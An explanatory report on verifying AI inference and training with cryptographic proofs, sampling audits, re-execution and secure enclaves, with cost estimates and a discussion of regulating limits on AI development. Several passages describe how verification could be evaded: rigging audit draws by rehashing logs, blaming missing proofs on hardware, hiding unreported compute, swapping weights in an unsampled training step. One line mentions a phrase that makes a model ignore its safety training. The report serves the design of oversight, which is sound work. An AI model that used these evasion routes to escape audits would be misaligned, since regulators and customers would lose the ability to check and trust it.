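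The attack does weaken the usual argument for security, though. Solberg's figure of 103 bits for Sable, like most such figures, assumes an ideal hash function, but the attack works with any real hash function that the circuit can compute.

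## Whether frontier-model inference can be proved at scale

At FlashProve's measured speed of 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token, proving everything a large AI service reads and writes would take hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Proving a small random sample would take hundreds. This estimate assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters, about six times as many as Llama 4 Maverick, and a service that handles a trillion tokens a day, counting prompts as well as replies. It also assumes that the prover would be just as fast per parameter on the larger model. One token then takes

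100·10⁹ × 0.56·10⁻¹² s = 0.056 GPU-seconds.

Proving a trillion tokens a day would take 56 billion GPU-seconds daily, or about 650,000 H100s running around the clock. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price Solberg used for Sable, that is $39 million a day, or $39 per million tokens. Halving either the model's active parameters or the traffic would halve the daily cost.

Proving a trillion tokens with FlashProve would take about 650,000 GPUs. Its overhead is 72 to 94 times relative to vLLM, so running the model on the same tokens without proofs would take only 7,000 to 9,000. Few companies would buy 70 times as much hardware to prove every reply. Proving a random 0.1 per cent of the requests would take about 650 GPUs, which adds 7 to 9 per cent to the hardware needed to run the model.

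### What a sample can catch

Suppose a provider substitutes k replies and an auditor checks each reply with probability q. A substituted reply escapes with probability 1 − q, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

For q = 0.1 per cent and k = 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The table shows the number of substitutions needed to reach 95 per cent at other audit rates, assuming the trillion tokens come from a billion requests of 1,000 tokens each.

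| Requests proved per day | GPUs for proving | Substituted replies for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 168,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 6,500 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 650 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 requests | 2 | 1 million |

A provider that wants to save money with a cheaper model has to use it on a large share of its traffic, and proofs generated on two GPUs would expose this within a day. An attacker who wants to slip a security hole into one customer's code needs to alter only one reply, and auditing 0.1 per cent of replies would miss it 999 times out of 1,000. That customer would need a proof of every reply. At the assumed speed, proving 1,000 tokens would cost about 4 cents if the prover can batch the request with others.

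The auditor would also need about 240 processor cores to check a million FlashProve proofs a day, and those proofs would total 19 terabytes, even if the proofs for the larger model were no bigger than Maverick's.

Sampling works only if the provider cannot tell which replies the auditor will check. Otherwise it could run the right model for those replies and one that is cheaper to run for the rest. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after the provider has sent the reply and a commitment to the scores behind each token.

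A regulator who draws from all customers' requests doesn't hold the replies, so the provider could publish the root of a hash tree over each hour's requests and replies, and customers could check that theirs are in it. The random numbers for the draw must come from outside the provider. If the provider derived them by hashing its own log, it could keep changing an irrelevant entry and rehashing until the draw missed every substitution. With 3,000 substitutions and an audit rate of 0.1 per cent, a draw misses all of them 5 per cent of the time, so about 20 attempts would be enough. A missing proof also has to count as a failed one, or the provider could blame a hardware fault whenever the draw hit a substituted reply.

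### From short windows to a frontier service

The 0.56 picoseconds figure comes from windows of 1,024 tokens, where attention takes little of the time. Longer contexts take more time per token. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable took 15.4 milliseconds per token to prove sequences of 4,096 tokens and 24.3 to prove a sequence of 16,384. Because of attention, the time per token should grow roughly linearly with context length, starting from 12.5 milliseconds and adding 0.7 for every thousand tokens. At 128,000 tokens it would be about 104 milliseconds, eight times as long as at 1,024. If every request were that long, proving would need more than 5,000 GPUs instead of 650. The increase would be smaller for models in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens. Attestable's prover slows down at a similar rate. The speeds noze quotes imply 1.45 times as much work per token at 16K as at 4K, compared with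 1.57 times for Sable.

Coding agents add to the problem because they resend the whole transcript at every step. If 50 steps each add 2,000 tokens, proving each step separately would cover 2.55 million rows, while one proof of the finished transcript, as in *zkAgent*, would cover 100,000.

**Memory.** According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI's summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes. FlashProve streams weights from the server's main memory, so a model with 4 trillion parameters at four bits each would need about 2.5 terabytes of main memory, which some existing servers have.

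The extra parameters also slow the prover, though not by much. Suppose the fixed 50 seconds per FlashProve batch grow tenfold, in proportion to total parameters, and the seven seconds per request grow sixfold, in proportion to active parameters. A batch of 24 would then take 26 minutes, or 0.064 GPU-seconds per token instead of 0.056. The GPU's own memory is a tighter limit. Sable could not fit a sequence of 32,768 tokens into 96 GB, and all published FlashProve and Sable results come from a single GPU.

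The verifier has to know which operations the model performs and in what order. FlashProve hides the weights but not the number of layers or experts, which companies often keep secret. A company could reveal the architecture only to an auditor bound by confidentiality, but then its customers could not check the proofs themselves. In principle, a second proof could solve this by showing that the first is valid without revealing it. Engineers would also need a protocol for every kind of layer that existing provers don't support.

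Companies serve floating-point models, so a provider would have to switch to an integer version to use FlashProve or Sable. Guo and colleagues consider integer-only models too inefficient on modern GPUs for real services. Sable's later measurements weaken this objection, since its integer model generated text only about a fifth more slowly than the FP8 version.

Porting the software may be harder. Anthropic trains and serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to a company video that Willison transcribed. An integer model would give identical results on all four, but someone would have to write and tune separate software for each.

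### Cheaper checks

An auditor who has the weights can run the model again. This takes about as much computation as processing the text once, so checking 0.1 per cent of a trillion tokens would need about nine GPUs instead of 650. TOPLOC, a 2025 method by Jack Min Ong and others, checks a finished reply in a single pass instead of regenerating it token by token. It uses locality-sensitive hashes, which stay similar when the underlying values change slightly, so ordinary rounding differences do not cause false alarms.

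DiFR, which also relies on re-execution, can detect when a provider has secretly rounded a model's weights to four bits. According to its abstract, 300 output tokens are enough to distinguish the rounded model from the original almost perfectly, and two are enough with compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values.

Rounding noise seems manageable when the auditor can compare scores directly. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) measured the total change in the score lists of small Llama and Qwen models. The change was at most 10.9 when the same model ran in different batches, and at least 471 after a single step of further training.

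Their own protocol lets a customer check a provider's work without rerunning the model. The provider computes on an encrypted prompt in which the customer has hidden three extra tokens whose correct scores are already known. A mask keeps these tokens from affecting the answer. The provider cannot tell them from the rest, so it has to run the right model on nearly every token. But a provider that skips one token out of 103 still passes 97 per cent of the time. The weights must be public, and the encryption takes far more computation than the check. One variant was about 15 times faster than zkLLM on a single pass of Llama-2-7B, but Sable has since beaten zkLLM by a larger factor, partly because it used a newer GPU.

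Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reduced the prover's extra work from minutes to milliseconds in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The prover commits to the execution trace, which contains all the values inside the network, in a hash tree, and then opens only a few entries. The verifier follows a random path from an output back to the input and recomputes each neuron on the path from the values that feed into it.

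In a network with inputs 1 and 2, two hidden neurons compute ReLU(2·1 + 1·2) = 4 and ReLU(1·1 − 1·2) = 0, and the output is 3·4 + 1·0 = 12. A provider could claim an output of 20 by reporting 8 for the second hidden neuron, and the output would pass the verifier's check because 3·4 + 1·8 = 20. The verifier would catch the false value if it then checked the second hidden neuron, but not if it checked the first.

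In this simplified version, a false value in one neuron among thousands would usually go undetected. The formal guarantee of Anchuri and colleagues therefore covers only a provider that ran a model with substantially different behavior, whose trace differs in many places. For other ways of cheating, they rely on experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, in which they tried to forge traces by using gradient descent, by working backward from a false output, and by swapping scores. None of these attempts escaped detection, but a cleverer method might. The opened values also reveal information about the model, so the protocol is not zero-knowledge.

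**IMMACULATE**, a framework from a team that includes zkGPT's Wenjie Qu, accepts floating-point models and measures how far they differ from a reference. The provider commits to the scores at each token as it serves a reply. For an audited request, it recomputes the scores with a 32-bit version of the model, keeping the original choices of tokens and experts, and proves how far apart the two sets of scores are. The measure is total variation distance, the amount of probability that one distribution would have to shift to match the other. For example, the distance between a 70/30 per cent split and a 50/50 split is 0.2.

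In tests with LLaMA3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 per cent of positions when the provider honestly ran the 16-bit model. The share rose to 1.7 per cent when the provider used FP8 instead, and to 11 per cent when it substituted LLaMA3-8B. A single audit detected a smaller model at least 42 per cent of the time, but the detection rate for FP8 was as low as 1.3 per cent. If a provider uses FP8 for a tenth of its requests, each audit has roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting it, so an auditor needs about 3,000 audits for a 95 per cent chance of detection.

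Detection takes longer in practice because Guo and colleagues tolerate up to three flagged requests a day to avoid accusing an honest provider. This lowers the chance of detection to about 30 per cent per day, though persistent cheating would almost certainly be detected within a month. Their false-alarm rate of less than one in 100,000 is a statistical extrapolation, because they had too few requests to measure it directly.

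Logging and committing slowed normal service by at most 1 per cent. At about a kilobyte per token, serving a trillion tokens a day would produce about a petabyte of logs daily, but the provider can delete them once the audit deadline has passed. Guo and colleagues describe the framework as working without trusted hardware, but their prototype recomputes audited requests in an enclave, an isolated part of an Intel processor that can certify which program it runs. This took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference on GPUs, more than FlashProve's overhead. FlashProve couldn't simply replace the enclave, because it does not prove 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

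**Trusted hardware.** Some GPUs have secure enclaves. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20 per cent on the H100, low enough to use them for every reply. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, including its handling of the secret keys. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, enclaves offer only limited protection against an owner who physically tampers with the chip, and current versions are generally impractical for models that take up several terabytes. A service like Claude's would need suitable enclaves on all four types of chip it runs on.

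| Method | Extra computation | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 72–94 times the GPU time, for each proved request | Cryptography and correct verifier code |
| Sampled trace | Milliseconds per request | Untested forgeries are hard too |
| IMMACULATE | Up to 1% on all requests, 400–900 times the run time on audited ones | CPU enclave, and a provider that cheats to save money |
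| Re-execution | About one more pass, for each checked request | Access to the weights |
| GPU enclave | About 20% on all requests | Chip manufacturer and physical security |

Methods that take less computation than a cryptographic proof are probably enough for the common commercial case of a provider quietly cutting corners to save money. Guo and colleagues assume a provider that cheats on at least 10 per cent of requests and never spends extra computation on deception. Most companies that cut corners would fit that description. Re-execution is enough whenever the model is open or a trusted auditor may hold the weights.

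Full proofs are harder to replace when the provider might spend heavily on deception, or when the two sides are rival companies or governments. Rivals would not share their weights, and each would distrust chips that the other controls. *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly concludes that trusted hardware is insufficient on its own against a state that runs the data center. A verifier can check a FlashProve proof with only an ordinary computer, the commitment and the architecture, but the guarantee covers only the requests that the provider proves.

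### Which model the fingerprint belongs to

A valid proof ties a reply to a set of committed weights, but it does not show that safety evaluators tested those weights. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a GKR protocol for a modified transformer, assigns this task to a trusted registrar. The registrar checks the model's declared structure and number ranges before fixing the commitment. The paper states that the protocol does not guarantee that the model was registered correctly or that it is a good model.

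Pogorelec points out that an outside evaluator currently can't confirm that customers get the model it tested. Evaluators can close part of this gap by demanding proofs during their tests. If the evaluator's proofs and the customers' proofs refer to the same commitment, both used the same weights. Any further training requires a new commitment, so customers would notice that the evaluation no longer applies.

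A model can behave differently in service than it did in tests, even with identical weights. The provider may put hidden instructions before the prompt or remove a filter that blocked dangerous answers during the tests. A proof could cover the instructions and the filter, but only if the agreed statement includes them. Evaluators may also have missed a flaw, such as a phrase that makes the model ignore its safety training. If someone used that phrase to get a harmful answer, the proof would confirm only that the model had computed the answer correctly.

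The statement being proved can also omit steps inside the model. Liang and colleagues' proof takes the normalization factors as given, so someone must compute or check them separately. For example, the correct factor for the row (1,7) is 0.2, but if the public statement contained 0.5, the proof would still confirm the incorrect result (0.5,3.5).

### Checking limits on AI development

Anthropic proposes several uses besides exposing tampered servers and dishonest routing services. Razzaq writes that users could verify where a text came from, and regulators could check that a provider serves only approved models.

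Anthropic's most ambitious proposal is to use proofs to check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A regulator could confirm that a company's chips are serving customers instead of building more powerful models. Anthropic writes only that proofs "could contribute to a toolkit" for such checks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for limits of this kind. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for AI legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

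*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a limit in which research on more capable models falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing, while serving customers takes 51 per cent. Each company would log every workload's GPU-hours, type, user and model, and disclose the totals.

Proofs of inference could support the customer share of such a log, but they don't show how many GPU-hours the work took. Suppose a company with 100,000 GPUs reports that 51,000 of them serve customers, and proves a sample of the replies. To convert tokens into GPUs, the regulator has to assume a speed. In FlashProve's comparison, vLLM reached at most 18 per cent of the H100's rated speed. If the regulator assumed that rate and the company's own software reached a third of the rated speed, about 28,000 GPUs could do the reported work. The company could use the other 23,000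 for secret research without invalidating any of the proofs.

A proof also doesn't show where or when the computation took place, so the company could have generated the replies on machines it never declared. It doesn't show who requested the replies either. Dean and Larsen's log distinguishes inference for customers from internal inference, but the same model might answer a paying customer or produce training data for its successor, and the proofs for both would look alike.

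Dean and Larsen argue that basic logging is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would face great pressure to cheat. They estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

Finding unreported computation requires evidence about the hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes sensors that record a data center's power consumption, which could reveal the general type of work without exposing the model. It also mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND to use challenges about the contents of a chip's memory, or proofs that the memory has been erased. A chip that must hold random data and respond quickly to challenges about it has no room in that memory for an undeclared model. These checks would limit what else a machine can do while it serves customers, but they would not identify the model that produced a reply, so a regulator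 would need both the checks and proofs of inference.

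## Whether training runs can be proved

Limits on AI development would also have to cover training, where proofs are much less advanced than for inference. The largest models with published training proofs have 13 billion parameters, but those proofs cover single fine-tuning steps that leave almost all the weights unchanged. For training that changes every weight, the best-documented results are for networks of about 10 million parameters.

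### What the proof has to cover

A training step starts with a forward pass, the same computation as inference, and compares the output with the right answer. A backward pass then computes how the error depends on each weight, and an update changes the weights slightly. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a single weight, 3, outputs 6 for the input 2. If the right answer is 4, the error is 2, and multiplying it by the input gives the gradient, 4. With a learning rate of 1/4, the new weight is 3 − 4/4 = 2, so the model now correctly outputs 4.

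A network layer computes Y = X·W, where X has one row per token. If G holds the gradients for Y, the backward pass computes Xᵀ·G to update W, and G·Wᵀ to pass back to the previous layer. Training therefore needs three matrix products where inference needs one, or about 6 operations per parameter and token instead of 2. Sumcheck handles the two extra products in the same way as the first. The transposes add no work, because the multilinear extension of Wᵀ at (r,s) equals the extension of W at (s,r).

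The proof must also cover the data. The trainer commits to the dataset in advance and shows that each batch contains the examples that the declared shuffling order prescribes. Otherwise, the trainer could leave out some examples, or repeat a few that plant a hidden behavior. Finally, each step must start from the weights the previous step produced. Proofs that one step changed a weight from 3 to 2 and that the next changed the same weight from 5 to 4 could both be valid, but they would not describe one training run.

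### zkDL and Kaizen

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which Haochen Sun worked on before zkLLM, proves complete training steps for networks with the ReLU activation function. For each value z that enters a ReLU, the prover commits to its absolute value a and a bit s, which is 1 if z is positive. Then z is a·(2s − 1), the output is a·s, and a gradient g passed back through the ReLU becomes g·s. For z = −3, a is 3 and s is 0, so both the output and the returned gradient are 0. The verifier checks all three equations together using random weights.

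Because the prover commits to the values on both sides of every ReLU, it can prove the layers in any order. zkDL stacks matrix products of the same shape from different layers and steps, and proves them with one sumcheck:

Z(w,r,s) = Σᵢ Σₖ eq(w,i)·X(i,r,k)·Y(i,k,s),

where i numbers the products. DeepProve later combined attention heads in the same way. Stacking 1,024 products adds only ten rounds.

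Sun and colleagues tested this on an A100 GPU with eight hidden layers, about 10 million parameters and batches of 64 small images. All figures are per training step:

| Steps proved together | Proving | Commitments | Proof | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, layer by layer | 49 s | 750 kB | 85 kB | 46 s |
| One, layers stacked | 6.2 s | 270 kB | 12 kB | 6.3 s |
| 16 | 0.84 s | 61 kB | 0.88 kB | 0.84 s |
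| 1,024 | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | 0.033 kB | 0.19 s |

In the abstract of the first version (IACR, 2023), the team reported less than a minute per step for a network with 200 million parameters. The current version does not repeat this result.

With zkDL, the verifier's work still grows with the length of the run. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which removes this growth through recursion. After each training step, the prover generates a GKR proof of the gradient computation. It then proves that this new proof and the proof for all earlier steps both pass verification, and that the new step continues from the previous weights. Only the latest proof has to be kept. Checking commitments inside another proof takes a lot of computation, so Kaizen uses commitments that the prover can merge across steps.

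For a version of VGG-11 with 10 million parameters and batches of 16, Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step. The proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a proving time of about 15 minutes for the same network. At 22 minutes per step, a run of 10,000 steps would take five months to prove. At zkDL's speed it would take under two and a half hours, although zkDL used a simpler kind of network and its proofs do not merge into one.

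### Language models with frozen weights

Proofs for larger models rely on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the correction can be the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 65,536 entries instead of 16.8 million. The prover can skip Xᵀ·G for the frozen matrix and reuse that matrix's original commitment.

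In *VeriLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved the forward pass, backward pass and update for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each step used a single training example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove on an A100, after a commitment that took 156 to 554 seconds. For the smallest model, the proof took 137 times as long as running the step without a proof (122 seconds against 0.89), although they report an overhead of about three orders of magnitude.

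Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, reran the code and measured 327 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens. Opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 12 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048, while the time to open the intermediate values rose from 7 to 68 seconds over that range. Verification was slower than in the original paper, taking 14 to 31 per cent of the proving time instead of about 1.5 per cent. Wang also worked on VeriLoRA, so this is not an independent check.

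*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster LoRA steps, at 17 to 31 seconds each for 2,048 tokens, and ties them to a committed dataset. Its final proof is 4 to 6 MB. According to Xia and colleagues, the paper does not report the model's size.

zkLLMPoT avoids the backward pass altogether. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then picks some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. The length of the training run makes no difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, the operations that Liang, Guo and colleagues timed took 131 seconds. Such a proof can confirm a claim about the model's performance, but it can't show which data or how much computation went into it, so it would not help to enforce a limit on training.

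### The cost of proving a frontier run

The best measured rate for proving inference is *Sable*'s 0.48 picoseconds per parameter and token. With three matrix products instead of one, proving a run with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take

3 × 0.48·10⁻¹² s × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 1.44·10¹² GPU-seconds,

or about 46,000 GPU-years. That is five and a half months on 100,000 GPUs, or $1 billion at $2.50 per GPU-hour. FlashProve's rate of 0.56 picoseconds gives 53,000 GPU-years.

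The training run needs 6·10²⁴ operations. An H100 is rated at about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and at 40 per cent of that speed it would take 475 years to do the training. The proof would take roughly 100 times as much computation as the training.

Committing to the new weights at every step would add little to this. FlashProve took 39 minutes to commit to 400 billion parameters, so 100 billion should take about 10 minutes. With 16 million tokens per batch, the run has 625,000 steps, so the commitments would take about 12 GPU-years in total.

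No system has been shown to prove training at Sable's rate, and there are reasons to expect training proofs to be slower. Sable rounds weights to 8-bit integers, but a single update is usually much smaller than one rounding step. If weights could only be multiples of 1/16, an update of 0.0001 would change nothing, so the trainer would need to keep a more precise copy. Each entry of Xᵀ·G is also a sum over every token in the batch. Sable's 31-bit field can hold the sum of about 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers, so a batch of 16 million tokens would need about 500 separate sums per entry. Measured training proofs are also slower. Xia and colleagues' result for VeriLoRA comes to 12 picoseconds per parameter and token, even though LoRA skips one of the three products.

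### A proposal to prove samples of the run

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes leaving the training in floating point and proving only parts of it. The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and slow training by a single-digit percentage. It contrasts this with an earlier estimate by Mauricio Baker and others that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

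The trainer first publishes fingerprints of the dataset, the initial weights and a private specification of the training procedure. During the run, the GPUs hash six arrays per layer at every step and publish the hashes in a chain. Auditors attach devices to the network that hash the traffic between servers, so the trainer can't make up records of a run that never took place.

The auditor commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only after the trainer's records are final. The seed selects the steps, layers and entries to check. The trainer reruns the selected steps from stored weights and supplies the values to a zkVM, which checks them against the published hashes. Special circuits in the zkVM reproduce the GPU's floating-point multiplication, addition and rounding.

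A full proof covers the first step, on data the auditor selects. For the rest of a 100,000-step run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of one layer's forward or backward pass, 100 of six consecutive layers, and ten of complete steps. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate these checks would cost $326,000, or 0.33 per cent of a $100 million training budget.

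The same proofs could enforce a limit on computation. Each proof would add the operations of its step to a running total and show that the total is still below the limit the trainer declared. Some violations would be easier to detect. If a trainer secretly used twice the declared data, half the inputs would be missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks would find a missing input with 99 per cent probability. The network devices would also count any extra steps.

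### What the estimate rests on

Sumcheck can't be used for floating-point matrix products, because the order of the additions affects the result. The zkVM instead recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each product. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 10⁻²⁰, but if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the check detects an error just 37 per cent of the time.

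Even with sampling, a full proof of one step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. Sumcheck could verify every multiplication in an integer version of the same step in about 20 minutes on one GPU, at three times Sable's inference rate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that training with 8-bit integers would remove the rounding problem, but say that no frontier model uses it throughout pre-training. They also cite recent work by Dor Bitan, Justin Thaler and others on a sumcheck that tolerates small errors, which might reduce the main part of the proving work 10- to 100-fold.

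The seven-hour estimate is for 2,048 tokens, while a real training step processes millions. This makes little difference to the forward pass, because the number of sampled entries stays the same. But each sampled entry of Xᵀ·G is a sum over all the tokens. According to the paper's formula, proving a full step with a batch of 16 million tokens would take more than 200 times as much computation, unless the auditor also sampled within these sums. The estimate also assumes a proving speed of a million constraints per second on each GPU, which has not been measured for these floating-point circuits.

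**Overhead.** The proposal requires every rerun to match the original bit for bit, so the GPUs must add numbers in the same order each time. Fixing the order slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 per cent for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent for 8,192. The hashing program that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested added 1.6 to 3.3 per cent, which they expect to cut to 0.5–1.5 per cent. The highest measured overheads add up to more than 11 per cent. Large runs also split single matrix products across the GPUs of a server, and existing ways to make communication between the GPUs repeatable reduce its bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent. The team proposes new software for this but has not built it.

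If the auditor samples 1,000 of 100,000 steps, a trainer who cheats in only one step has about a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection. That one step could be enough to swap in weights from a secret run, and every later step would then be honest. Full proofs of all 100,000 steps would prevent this, but at the paper's price of $14,000 each they would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget.

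Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. One of these errors could make an honest trainer fail a check, so a dishonest trainer who fails could blame the hardware.

The design so far covers only the pre-training of dense models in one data center. It would need extensions for mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, which the paper describes as increasingly important for frontier models, and for training across several sites.

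The 36 months also depend on progress on 13 open problems, three of which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider critical. The first two are to write a fast attention program that always adds in the same order and to find a reliable way to match network traffic to the arrays it carries. The third is to prove a backward pass in native floating point for a transformer with at least a million parameters, which no one has done. They call this the riskiest step because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.
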